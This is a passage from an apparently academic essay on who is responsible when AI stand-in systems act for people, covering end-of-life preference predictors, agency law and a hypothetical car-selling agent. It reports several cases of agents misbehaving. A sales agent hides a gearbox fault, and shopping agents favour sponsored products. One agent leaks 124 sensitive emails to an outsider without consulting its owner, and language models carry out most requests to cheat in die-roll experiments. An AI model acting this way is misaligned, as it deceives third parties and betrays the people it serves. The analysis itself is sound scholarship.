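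That number means little without the base rate, the share of people who say yes. Three other analyses of the same survey give this rate for slightly different groups. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* reports that 58.6% wanted resuscitation, Meier and colleagues report 63.3%, and *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports 65.2%. A model that always answered yes would therefore be right about 59% to 65% of the time. The best real model improves on that by between 5 and 12 percentage points.

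According to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, the partners were right around 58% of the time, which is no better than always answering yes, but many of them said they didn't know. In Meier and colleagues' overlapping sample, 27.3% of partners gave a wrong answer about resuscitation. If about 58% were right and 27% were wrong, the remaining 15% gave no answer, and those who did answer were right about 68% of the time (58 ÷ 85). This is a rough calculation because the two samples aren't identical.

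| Way of predicting the answer on resuscitation | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Always answer yes | About 59% to 65% |
| Partners, counting "don't know" as wrong | About 58% |
| Partners who gave an answer | About 68% |
| Best model | 70.6% |

On these figures, the model does much better than partners mostly because it always answers. That is an advantage when somebody has to decide, but a partner who admits to not knowing also gives the doctors useful information. A model that could decline to answer might do better on the cases it did answer.

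The base rate matters even more for the question closest to the one doctors usually face. In Meier and colleagues' sample, 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging measures after an accident, stroke or heart attack if they were unlikely to regain capacity. Software that always predicted refusal would therefore be right 94.6% of the time without any information about the patient, compared with 81.3% for the partners.

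Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes a system makes. The rule of always answering yes is wrong about everyone who would refuse resuscitation. In the patient case, the daughter needs to know how often the model is right when it predicts a refusal, because acting on a mistaken prediction may kill someone who wanted to live. The overall figure of 70.6% doesn't measure this.

Finally, the survey answers may not be the right thing to predict. Only 9.3% of respondents knew how unlikely a 70-year-old is to survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital and go home, and those who knew were about 18 percentage points less likely to want resuscitation. Even a perfect predictor would therefore reproduce many answers that people might have changed after a short conversation with a doctor.

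### Tests of more personal systems

The podcast reports that demographic details such as age and sex were the strongest predictors in Starke and colleagues' models, ahead of medical history and personal values. If that holds generally, personalisation may not improve predictions much. The few tests of more personal systems have had mixed results.

Sim and colleagues asked 15 people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, to train an AI agent as their proxy and then respond to five scenarios about resuscitation, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in dispute. The agent agreed with the participants on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). But in each round the participants stated their preferences on one screen and saw the scenario on the next. The result shows that a language model can apply preferences it has just received. This is useful, but it is easier than predicting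 a choice from data gathered years earlier. Many people would also want resuscitation after a treatable infection but not in the last weeks of life, so the base rate could again account for some of the agreement.

Agreement with the person also doesn't show whether the system would do better than that person's surrogate. A more informative test would be to give the same scenarios to the person, their surrogate and the system. Researchers would then show the surrogate the system's prediction and ask again, because an accurate prediction makes no difference to the patient if the surrogate ignores it. The test would need a fair number of patient-surrogate pairs, since one unusual patient can affect several answers.

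Other studies suggest that a system's accuracy depends heavily on how it learns from a person's answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4, now an old model, a sample of each person's choices between treatments, and it predicted further choices with about 70% accuracy. In an experiment that varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

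*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict how a person would allocate a donated kidney among patients, which depends on the person's moral views and not on wishes about their own care. Putting 20 of a person's decisions into the prompt made the models little or no better at predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached about 82% accuracy, so the decisions contained enough information to predict the individual, but the language models failed to use it. A dilemma-trained system that merely pastes a patient's old answers into a prompt could have the same weakness.

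### What 85% is a percentage of

Supporters of the P4 often mention a much larger experiment, in which Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 real people. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, on subjects from childhood to immigration policy. A language model then used the interview to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey. The simulations scored about 85%.

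This does not mean that they got 85% of the answers right. The participants took the same survey again two weeks later and didn't always repeat themselves. Park and colleagues divided each simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

score = (share of answers the simulation matched) ÷ (share of answers the person repeated)

If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a simulation that matched 68% would score 0.68 ÷ 0.80, or 85%. The adjustment is sensible, since no simulation should have to predict a person better than that person does. But comparing the adjusted score with an ordinary accuracy figure makes the simulation look far better than it is, because a surrogate who is right 68% of the time would also score 85% after the same adjustment.

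Earp and colleagues explain the ratio correctly but then overlook it when they write that 85% accuracy, if a P4 could achieve it, would be much better than that of most human surrogates. The comparison is true, but the simulations were not 85% accurate. Marchegiani, who opposes the P4, makes a similar mistake in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) by describing the simulations as correct 84% of the time.

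Marchegiani objects more convincingly that Park and colleagues tested a different technology. Their model had the whole interview in its prompt, while a P4 would be fine-tuned on years of messages and would answer without any of that text in its prompt. The questions also differed. The survey covers matters like government spending and the existence of God, and a person who answers those consistently may never have thought about ventilators. The experiment shows that a two-hour interview reveals a lot about someone, but it is still unknown whether that includes what they would want in intensive care.

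### Why a real prediction can rarely be checked

All of these studies compare predictions with answers from people who could speak, but a system in use makes predictions about people who can't. Earp and colleagues give four reasons why nobody can then establish whether a prediction was right. There may be no record of the patient's view. The patient can't confirm the prediction at the time. If the doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask later. And if the patient recovers, their answer may differ from the one they would have given before, since a serious illness can change what a person values.

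The last two reasons also make it hard to learn from mistakes. Suppose a hospital keeps a list of mistaken predictions. Patients who recover after unwanted treatment can complain, so the list will include some people whom the model wrongly expected to want treatment. It will include hardly anyone whom the model wrongly expected to refuse, because most of them will be dead. Developers who used this list to correct the model would push it towards predicting refusal. It would then wrongly predict refusal more often, a mistake the list rarely records.

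Earp and colleagues point out that human surrogates can't check their judgments afterwards either. Switching to best interests wouldn't tell the daughter what her parent would have wanted. They recommend comparing the available methods on proxy cases. Researchers can give healthy people detailed hypothetical scenarios, then see whether a surrogate or a P4 comes closer to their answers. They can also study people who are about to lose capacity, make predictions from older data only, and compare these with what each person says shortly before losing capacity and, in some cases, after recovery.

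Hypothetical scenarios can replace part of what is missing. They allow a fair ranking of methods, because every method is tested on the same questions, and they give an average error rate. But they measure what people say about an imagined illness while they are comfortable. They also can't show whether the prediction for a particular patient is right. If a system is right seven times out of ten, three families in ten will act on a false prediction and never find out.

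In the patient's case, people can later examine whether the model had performed well in tests on similar questions, and whether the daughter and the doctors had good reason to rely on it.

### Whether accuracy is enough for autonomy

Some philosophers would deny that following a predictor respects the patient's autonomy, even if the predictor were nearly always right. In BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024), the bioethicist Annoni argues that respect for autonomy depends not only on delivering the "right" treatment but also on how the decision is made. An arranged marriage to the person you would have picked is still not your choice, and on Annoni's view an accurate prediction has much the same defect.

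Earp and colleagues accept that the process matters. According to Marchegiani, they reply that a P4 draws on the patient's own recorded words and behaviour, and so keeps a connection to the patient's values that a P3 lacks. Annoni was not persuaded, because old messages reveal attitudes and inclinations rather than decisions. Someone who has dreaded hospitals all their life may still agree to a ventilator when asked. Annoni holds that the preferences that command respect are those the patient expressed through a specific act of self-determination, such as an advance directive.

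Annoni seems right to distinguish having an attitude from making a decision, and the distinction matters for responsibility, since a patient who wrote gloomy emails hasn't decided anything in the way that one who signed a directive has. But this is a limited objection to using a P4, because by the time anyone consults one, the patient can no longer decide, and the daughter's guess isn't the patient's own decision either. If her guess is still worth making because it honours what her parent cared about, a more accurate guess is better for the same reason. Annoni allows something close to this, and thinks such tools could be justified because they honour the patient's unique identity and relieve surrogates of some of their burden.

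The objection is also weaker against some designs. The patient in the case gave interviews specifically so that a model could learn from them, which is at least a deliberate act. Several of the P4's friendlier critics would go further. Ballantyne and Style suggest using it to draft an advance directive, which the person could correct and approve while well. Milian and Bhattacharyya have a similar idea for living wills. Once the person has approved an answer, it is their own decision, whoever or whatever drafted it. This meets Annoni's demand, but only for the situations in the draft. For any other illness, the family would still have to rely on a prediction.

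### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani grants the aims of the P4 for the sake of argument and asks whether it could ever meet them. It is supposed to be accurate and to base its answer on evidence about the individual, not on population statistics. If the patient's data contain relevant evidence, the family would do better to read it directly, and the P4 is unnecessary. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training, which makes it a P3 that only looks more personal, and so unhelpful and probably misleading.

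Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives. In one version, Alice told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A P4 might correctly predict that she wouldn't want life support, but the message is better evidence because it comes with a date, a recipient and the rest of a thoughtful conversation, all of which fine-tuning removes. In another version, Alice never mentioned anything relevant, and the P4 still produces a confident answer.

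In the hardest and most realistic version of the case, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that condemned withdrawing life support, and her messages often repeat its teaching. Recently she told a friend she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the teaching to her family because she feared their judgment. A model that learns from how often she expressed each view will probably predict that she would want to stay on life support. Developers could give more weight to recent or private messages, but that would not separate her doubts from what she was telling her family, since both sets of messages are recent and private.

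Marchegiani proposes a patient preference retriever in place of the P4. It would search the patient's data and show the family the relevant passages word for word, with dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would then interpret the passages themselves. Marchegiani admits that this could invade the patient's privacy, because the search may turn up an affair or a private conversation that the patient never meant the family to see.

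The retriever would be an improvement for a patient like the first Alice. But the argument works only if evidence is either clear enough to read directly or absent, and a lot of evidence is neither. Someone might have answered 20 dilemmas, none involving pneumonia. Each answer shows a little about how they weigh independence against time with their family. No single answer settles whether they would accept a ventilator, but together the answers may make one choice much more likely. With a retriever, the daughter would see all 20 answers but have to combine them herself. The small network in *Who Gets the Kidney?* did this kind of combining well using only the individual's own decisions, so its predictions were neither unnecessary nor based on what other people think.

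A retriever also does more interpreting than its description suggests. Marchegiani's sample output for Alice lists her registration as an organ donor as evidence that she may not have wanted treatment, and her remark that faith is a big part of who she is as evidence that she may have. Both are rather weak guesses. Many organ donors, for example, would want doctors to do everything possible first. The family can see and reject these guesses, which they couldn't do with a fine-tuned model, but the software has still shaped what they think the evidence is.

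Earp and colleagues offer a different defence. A P4 could give reasons along with its prediction, such as a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. The family could then judge whether the reason was a good one. This only helps if the email exists, and language models can invent plausible sources. Marchegiani notes that nobody can yet reliably trace a fine-tuned model's output back to a particular piece of the patient's data. A P4 that gave reasons would therefore need something like a retriever to check them. Combining the two largely removes the need to choose between them, because the system can show the family the passages, offer a prediction based on them, and report when it found nothing relevant.

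None of this does much for patients who have no one to speak for them. Six of Sim and colleagues' 15 participants could not name a person they would trust to act for them. Earp and colleagues find it hard to imagine a better guide to such patients' former wishes than a P4 or something like it, but they want institutional safeguards because these patients are so vulnerable. Whether a retriever gave a stranger messages to interpret or a P4 gave the stranger an answer, nobody at the bedside would know the patient well enough to notice if the interpretation or answer was wrong.

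## The view that whoever delegates is responsible

However well or badly a stand-in system copies someone, a person or an institution decided to use it. The army medical service put the triage system at the post, and the car owner told the personal agent to sell the car. The simplest answer to who is responsible starts from that decision and holds that whoever acts through another acts themselves. Lawyers know this principle as *qui facit per alium facit per se*, and most people accept it in ordinary life. If someone sends a friend to lie to the neighbours, the sender is responsible for the lie too.

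On this view, the owner is equally responsible whether or not the agent haggles the way the owner would. Whether supplying the judgment makes someone responsible is a separate question.

### Hobbes on authors and actors

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of this view in *Leviathan*. He compares anyone who acts for another to an actor on a stage, and calls the person who owns the actor's actions the "author". People own actions in this sense much as they own goods. The author has a right to do something, which Hobbes calls authority, and commissions the actor to do it. If the actor then makes an agreement, it binds the author as much as if the author had made it in person.

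Hobbes also applies this to breaches of the law of nature, the basic rules of conduct that reason can discover. If an actor has already promised to obey an author who then commands such a breach, only the author does wrong. So if a human assistant had promised to follow the car owner's orders, and the owner then ordered the assistant to hide the failing gearbox, the assistant would be innocent. Few people would accept that today, but it is less strange when the assistant is a program, because hardly anyone wants to call a program guilty.

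For Hobbes, the author, meaning the person who delegates, is responsible for what the actor does within the commission, "but no further". Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what the author has allowed does so at their own risk. If an actor only pretends to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone, since there is no other author. This works for humans because a dishonest assistant can be held liable. A program can't be, so if it oversteps, Hobbes's rule would release the owner and leave the buyer with nobody to complain to.

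Hobbes also discusses people and things that cannot authorise anyone to represent them. An overseer can represent a bridge and a master can represent a hospital, but their authority has to come from whoever owns or governs the bridge or hospital. Likewise, a guardian can represent a child or someone who has lost the use of reason, but that person becomes the author of what the guardian does only if they later gain or regain their reason and judge the act reasonable.

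These passages are about things that somebody represents, not about representatives such as a personal agent. But the same reasoning applies if the car owner's agent sets up a second program to answer buyers' messages. The agent has no rights of its own to pass on, so any authority the second program has must come from the owner.

### What the car owner authorised

The law of agency, which governs acting for someone else, developed this idea in much more detail. Its main US summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which courts treat as a leading guide, though it isn't a statute. An agency relationship begins when one person (the principal) shows that they want another (the agent) to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees.

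The owner in the seller case clearly assented by asking the agent to sell the car, and clearly had control because they could set a minimum price, ask to see the listing or call off the sale. It is harder to show that the agent agreed, and critics emphasize this.

The owner's assent covered hiding the gearbox only if the agent had *actual authority* to hide it. An agent has actual authority for an act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has expressed, that the principal wants it done. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss hands over an urgent document at 3 p.m. that has to reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it, and the assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although two other services cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to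 do so, because a reasonable person would have thought the boss wanted it. A principal who gives incomplete instructions has to accept any reasonable way the agent fills the gaps.

The car owner's instructions left a large gap. A human assistant who had read all the owner's emails might well conclude that the owner wanted the usual silence about faults. But authority depends on what the principal expressed to the agent, and the owner wrote most of those emails to other people. If the owner supplied them to teach the agent how the owner sells things, the emails look like part of the instructions. If the owner supplied them only to teach the agent the owner's writing style, the agent has acted on a wish the owner never conveyed to it.

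A court might not need to settle this, since in many places a private seller may legally keep quiet about a fault as long as they don't lie about it. The buyer still has a moral complaint, because the owner's side knew about the gearbox and the buyer would have wanted to know.

### When the agent disobeys

Suppose the owner had written, "Mention anything that's wrong with the car," and the agent still didn't mention the faulty gearbox. It had no actual authority to leave that out. Hobbes would release the owner, but modern law often would not, because it also recognises *apparent authority*. A principal is bound if the buyer reasonably believes that the agent has authority and if that belief comes from something the principal did. The owner let the agent advertise the car in their name. That gave buyers good reason to think it could describe the car and agree a price, and an instruction they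 never saw doesn't change this.

A stand-in system writes as its owner would, so the buyer may think they are corresponding with the owner and have no beliefs about an agent. The nearest rule in the Restatement concerns undisclosed principals, whose existence the other party doesn't know about. Such a principal can't rely on secret limits to the agent's authority that the other party would not reasonably have expected. It would be odd to treat an owner more leniently because the buyer mistook the agent for the owner.

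Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that the law puts this risk on the principal because other people would stop dealing with agents if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones. This is a good reason to make the owner pay to repair the buyer's gearbox, but a weak reason to blame an owner who gave clear instructions, checked the draft listing and missed a change that the agent made an hour later. We can infer little about that owner's character from the concealment.

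The law would normally let the owner recover the loss from a disobedient agent. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent with permission to spend $100 spends $150 and has to cover the extra $50. If a human agent sold the car for $3,000 when the owner had set a minimum of $4,000, the agent might owe the owner $1,000. A program has no money, so the owner has to absorb the loss or try to recover it from the company behind the program.

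### When the owner keeps the money

In another version, the owner first learns of the listing a week after the sale. They then read the agent's messages, see that it never mentioned the gearbox, and keep the money.

This may be *ratification*, which means approving an act after someone has done it on your behalf. The law then treats the act as though the principal had authorised it from the start. Knowingly keeping the benefits can count as approval. But the principal must know the important facts and accept the whole transaction, so the owner can't approve the price and reject the description that helped to get it. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that a principal can be liable for an agent's wrongful conduct if they authorised or ratified it.

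Ratification makes the moral case against the owner much stronger, because it removes the excuse of ignorance. The owner now knows that the buyer paid too much for a car with a bad gearbox, and can put it right. But the legal rule involves a fiction, because an owner who finds out a week after the sale didn't deceive the buyer at the time. They are to blame for profiting from the deception once they know about it, and for leaving the buyer with the loss.

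Some people who delegate to AI accept responsibility for errors they did not intend. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who used AI tools to run much of a business, including customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, the chief executive honoured them and kept testing the software to prevent more mistakes.

### Employers and careless supervisors

The rule that employers are responsible for what their employees do at work depends on who counts as an employee and what counts as work. An employee is an agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how the work is done. An act is outside the scope of the work if it is part of an independent course of action that the employee doesn't intend to serve the employer.

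If the owner's agent counted as an employee, hiding the gearbox problem would fall within the scope of its work, because it helped to sell the car. A harder case would be an agent that started sending the buyer insults about their family. If a human employee did this, a court could ask whether it was a clumsy bargaining tactic or a private grudge. It is much less clear what that question means for a program, which has no private life.

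Kolt points to a different rule, closer to ordinary blame, that makes a principal liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. An owner who knows they hide faults from buyers, but still trains a sales agent on their own emails and doesn't read the listing, has been careless in both training and supervision.

This rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits AI agents, because their behaviour is so hard to predict. Harm is easier to foresee in the seller case than in most. The owner needs to know how they themselves behave when they sell things, but very little about AI, to predict what a good copy of them would do. The more accurate the copy, the weaker the excuse that the harm was unforeseeable. However, people are often poor judges of their own habits, and an owner who sincerely believes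 they are honest with buyers may be surprised by an accurate copy.

### Automated agents in statutes and courts

US contract law has allowed for automated agents for decades. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets programs form a contract even if no human saw what they did or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract merely because an "electronic agent" helped make it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

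The car owner therefore can't escape the sale just by saying they never saw the listing. But these laws treat the program more like a tool that a person uses to make contracts, without making it an agent in the full legal sense. The federal condition leaves open when the program's action is attributable to that person.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It awarded the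 passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable because the airline itself had not taken reasonable care to make sure that the chatbot was accurate. People often cite the case as proof that companies answer for their AI agents, but it doesn't settle what would happen to a company that had taken every reasonable precaution.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trader's program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake. The court judged whether the trader had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake by what the programmer knew and had in mind when writing the program, and it ruled against the exchange.

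This approach works for a program that does exactly what someone wrote it to do. It fits the seller case badly because nobody wrote a rule about hiding gearbox problems. The agent learned to do this from the owner's emails, so a court would instead have to ask what the owner knew when giving the agent those emails.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants say that screening tools from Workday, a software company, discriminated against them. In 2024 a federal judge in California let them argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its tools, and in May 2025 the judge allowed an age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of a larger group. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. The agent in this argument is the company, not its software, and a company can agree to terms, hold money and appear in court.

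These disputes show that courts have been reluctant to accept that responsibility lies with the software alone, although none of the disputes involved a system that copied an individual.

### Whether software can be an agent at all

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that agency law fits AI systems badly. A human agent agrees to the job and owes the principal loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure of important facts. If the agent breaks these duties, the principal can sue. An AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it.

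Loyalty is a particular problem because someone other than the user usually runs the system. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user had set a limit of $500 and may never learn about the cheaper offer. Cheong and colleagues cite Wu and others, who tested 23 language models and found that most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A human agent who did this secretly would break the duty of loyalty.

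A defender of the delegation view can accept all of this. The duties of loyalty and obedience mainly protect the principal from the agent, while the buyer of the car has a complaint against the principal and can make it without showing that the program promised anyone anything. If the program is only a tool, the owner seems to have acted even more directly than if they had hired somebody. Kolt cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

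That reply is right about the buyer, but it moves too easily from "not an agent" to "the owner did it". We excuse people whose tools fail in ways they couldn't have expected, as when the brakes fail on a newly serviced car. Also, as Cheong and colleagues point out, a human agent who commits fraud is personally liable for it, even when acting within their authority. A human assistant who hid the gearbox would therefore share the blame with the owner. Replacing the assistant with software removes the assistant's share, which doesn't automatically pass to the owner.

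### How much control the user has

Cheong and colleagues also object that the user of an AI agent is only one of several parties who control it. One company may train the model, another run it, and a third build the application and write hidden instructions for the model. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 required its models to put the platform's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. A car owner's agent may therefore already have instructions that take priority over the owner's.

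Outsiders can interfere as well. Cheong and colleagues describe experiments by Shapira and others in which an AI agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information in response to a request that someone other than its owner presented as urgent. In one case, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner about an outsider's request but complied without doing so.

Agency law has never required complete control, though. According to the Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, a principal's control is always incomplete because "no agent is an automaton". An employer can't observe an employee's thoughts, just as the car owner can't inspect a language model's weights. A principal who can give instructions, check the work and end the arrangement usually has enough control.

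If responsibility depends too closely on the control people actually use, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs, as the philosopher Matthew Oliver warns in a passage Kolt quotes. The car owner who never opens the listing would be better off than the one who reads it carefully and misses something. It makes more sense to base responsibility on what the owner could reasonably have checked and stopped.

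By that test, the objection is strong in some cases and weak in others. The owner could have found the missing gearbox by reading one page, but had no way to find a secret instruction to favour quick sales. Most owners would also not know how to stop a stranger from tricking the agent into revealing their emails. Kolt suggests basing liability partly on who could have prevented a harm and who has the resources to repair it. In cases like the last two, that will often mean the companies that built or ran the system.

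### Liability without blame

Much of agency law makes people pay whether or not they did anything wrong. If a delivery driver runs someone over through a moment's inattention, the firm is liable even if it hired a careful driver, trained them well and kept the van well maintained. It would be strange to say that the firm's owner had behaved badly. The rule ensures that the victim is compensated and encourages firms to be careful, even when no one at the firm is to blame.

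The statutes on electronic contracts show that the car owner may be bound by the agent's deal, but they don't show that the owner is a cheat. This is probably the most serious problem with using the law to support the delegation view.

Kolt cites a principle from the legal scholar Paula Dalley that helps explain what the law does establish. Someone who chooses to do business through an agent must bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice. The principle is moral as well as legal. The owner gets the money and saves an afternoon of answering messages, so it seems unfair to leave the buyer with the cost. The owner can therefore owe the buyer an explanation, and perhaps the price of a gearbox, even if the owner meant no harm.

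Blame requires something more, such as telling the agent to conceal the fault, being careless about an obvious risk, or keeping the money after learning the truth. In the original seller case, the owner knew about the gearbox and their own sales habits, which is a fairly strong basis for blame. That basis is much weaker in the version where they told the agent to mention every fault.

### Instructions that leave the cheating unsaid

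People can also give an agent vague instructions on purpose, so that it does something they would rather not ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments across four main studies to test whether AI makes this easier (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025).

In the first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and either reported the results themselves or had a machine report them. They earned one cent for each point reported. Reporting honestly earned 35 cents in total, and cheating as much as possible raised that to only 60. The second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional, and about half of those who could delegate did so. The results for people who delegated were very similar in both studies.

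| How people reported the rolls | What they did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Entered each result | About 95% |
| Through rules | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Through training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

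The last figure looks worse than it is because the dial had seven settings and Köbis and colleagues counted only the most accurate one as honest. Someone who turned the dial at random would be counted as honest about 14% of the time. Someone who chose the second-most accurate setting, perhaps without much thought, was counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls instead, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole effect.

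The training-data condition is the closest to the seller case. People who chose a dishonest set of examples never had to write "report a six when you roll a two", but they could see what the examples were like, and a separate group of participants correctly predicted how machines trained on each set would usually behave. The people who chose the dishonest examples could therefore hardly claim to be surprised by the result. Much the same is true of an owner who supplies emails full of omissions because they will make the agent good at selling cars, but not of one who supplies them without thinking about the omissions. The experiment doesn't show how common each kind of owner is.

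In a supplementary study, people chose an agent after seeing a record of its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This resembles choosing a stand-in system because of the person it copies. A dealer who wanted to sell bad cars could model an agent on their least scrupulous salesperson without ever mentioning dishonesty.

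The third study compared human and machine agents. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and another 975 were recruited to carry instructions out. By their own account, the writers requested some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and there was no clear evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from humans. But three of the four language models complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and the fourth with 79%, while many of the human agents reported honestly even though it cost them money.

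In a fourth study, researchers asked people to declare earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Machines again complied with requests to cheat more often than human agents did. Across the two studies, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, and machines roughly 60% to 95%. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance, especially when the researchers added them to the end of the user's instructions. All four models are now out of date, and newer ones may refuse more often.

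These results give the delegation view some unexpected support. A human assistant who receives a dishonest order has to decide whether to follow it, and we blame the assistant partly for that decision. If a machine nearly always obeys, the outcome depends much more on the person who gave the order. The same is true when someone leaves an order vague in the hope that the machine will understand what they want. Asking for results while taking care not to learn how the machine gets them is a choice, and it should count against the person who delegated.

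We can learn only so much about selling a car or ranking casualties from a game played for a few cents. Köbis and colleagues also measured only how people behave, which doesn't settle who deserves blame. But they recommend against designs that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions, and that is good advice for anyone building a personal agent. For example, the car owner's agent could ask, "Do you want me to mention the gearbox?", and an owner who answered no would have very little defence.

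### People who authorised nothing

The delegation view applies less readily to the experienced medic, who isn't the principal and can't give the system instructions or withdraw it from the post. The army medical service can do both, so on this view the service is responsible for using the ranking. The medic's consent to the copying may matter for some other reason.

Patients fit the role of principal even less well. Under the Restatement, a person can act as a principal only if they would have the capacity to do the same thing themselves when the agent acts. An agent's authority normally ends once the agent has notice that the principal has permanently lost capacity, but a written document can keep the authority in force or make it begin when capacity is lost. A patient could use such a document to name their daughter to decide for them, and could perhaps ask her to follow a model's predictions.

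The interviews in the original case show that the patient agreed to let a model make predictions, though perhaps not that they wanted anyone to act on the predictions. If the patient had given no interviews, and the hospital had trained the model on their old messages after they fell ill, they would have delegated nothing to it, however accurate it was. They would never have asked it to do anything, and they would have no way to correct it or switch it off.

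Hobbes would reach the same conclusion. In his account, others can represent a person who has lost the use of reason, but their authority has to come from a source other than that person. If the patient recovered and judged the decision reasonable, Hobbes would then count them as its author. A patient who dies after doctors withhold a ventilator can't do this. In this version of the case, the hospital chose to build the model and the daughter chose to rely on it. The parent did not make the decision, though it might comfort the daughter to hear that they had.

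## The view that the person copied is responsible

The experienced medic gave no orders on the day the stranger died, so a theory that blames whoever delegated the decision hardly applies to the medic. But the loyalty that put the stranger second was the medic's own, and it's natural to think that this bears on who is responsible. On the boldest version of this view, a faithful copy's choices belong to the person it copies, wherever that person is. The medic would then be responsible for ranking the stranger second even if the army had built the profile in secret.

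Few philosophers hold that likeness alone makes someone responsible. Karpus and Strasser (2025) come close in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, observing that the more closely a replica matches someone's psychology, the more inclined we might be to hold that person at least partly responsible for what it does, with or without their consent. They call this "rather repugnant" and leave the question open. The view still deserves a proper argument, because it can draw on respectable theories of responsibility.

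### Acts that express a person's values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes moral responsibility as depending on whether a person has the right relation to their own actions. In one family of theories, we are responsible for actions that express what we care about. Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from desires about desires. Two addicts may take the same drug out of the same craving, but one hates the craving and the other is glad to have it. Only the second fully endorses taking the drug. Gary Watson made a similar point about values, arguing that an action is fully someone's own when their motive agrees with what they think is worthwhile.

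Neither theory was meant for copies, but a defender of the likeness view can build on them:

1. People are responsible for choices that express their values.
2. A faithful copy's choices express the values of the person copied.
3. So the person copied is responsible for those choices.

Suppose a medic has thought hard about loyalty and believes soldiers fight better when they know their own medics will put them first. The medic would defend this priority to anyone. If responsibility depends on whether a decision expresses a person's values, it seems arbitrary to care whether the medic or software copying the medic applied the priority.

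The second premise is the weak one. A medic in another country who has never heard of the system might happen to have exactly the same priorities. The ranking would match this medic's values just as well, but nobody would hold the medic responsible for the stranger's death. So a person is responsible only if their values helped to produce the choice, as well as matching it. Karpus and Strasser suggest a similar condition when they discuss how part of one person might live on in another. The second person may need to have learned the relevant beliefs and desires from the first, instead of arriving at them independently.

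The experienced medic meets this condition, because the army measured the medic's answers and set the system to match. But a teacher could meet it too. If the experienced medic had spent years training the junior medic and had passed on a fierce loyalty to the unit, the experienced medic's values would have helped produce the junior medic's decisions. We might criticise the teaching, but we wouldn't say the teacher chose who was treated first.

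A defender can reply that the junior medic is an adult who has made the teacher's values their own, whereas the software can't take responsibility for anything. That difference is real, but it only rules out blaming the software. The defender still has to explain why the software's choice counts as the choice of the medic it copies, when a student's choice doesn't count as the teacher's. The idea that a digital twin extends its original might explain this.

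### Whether a copy extends the person

In *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) call AI twins "intimate extensions" of individuals and argue that people should be the moral and legal owners of twins built from their data. Owners usually have duties as well as rights. A dog's owner, for example, can be liable if it bites a neighbour. If the medic owns the twin, the medic may also be responsible for its mistakes.

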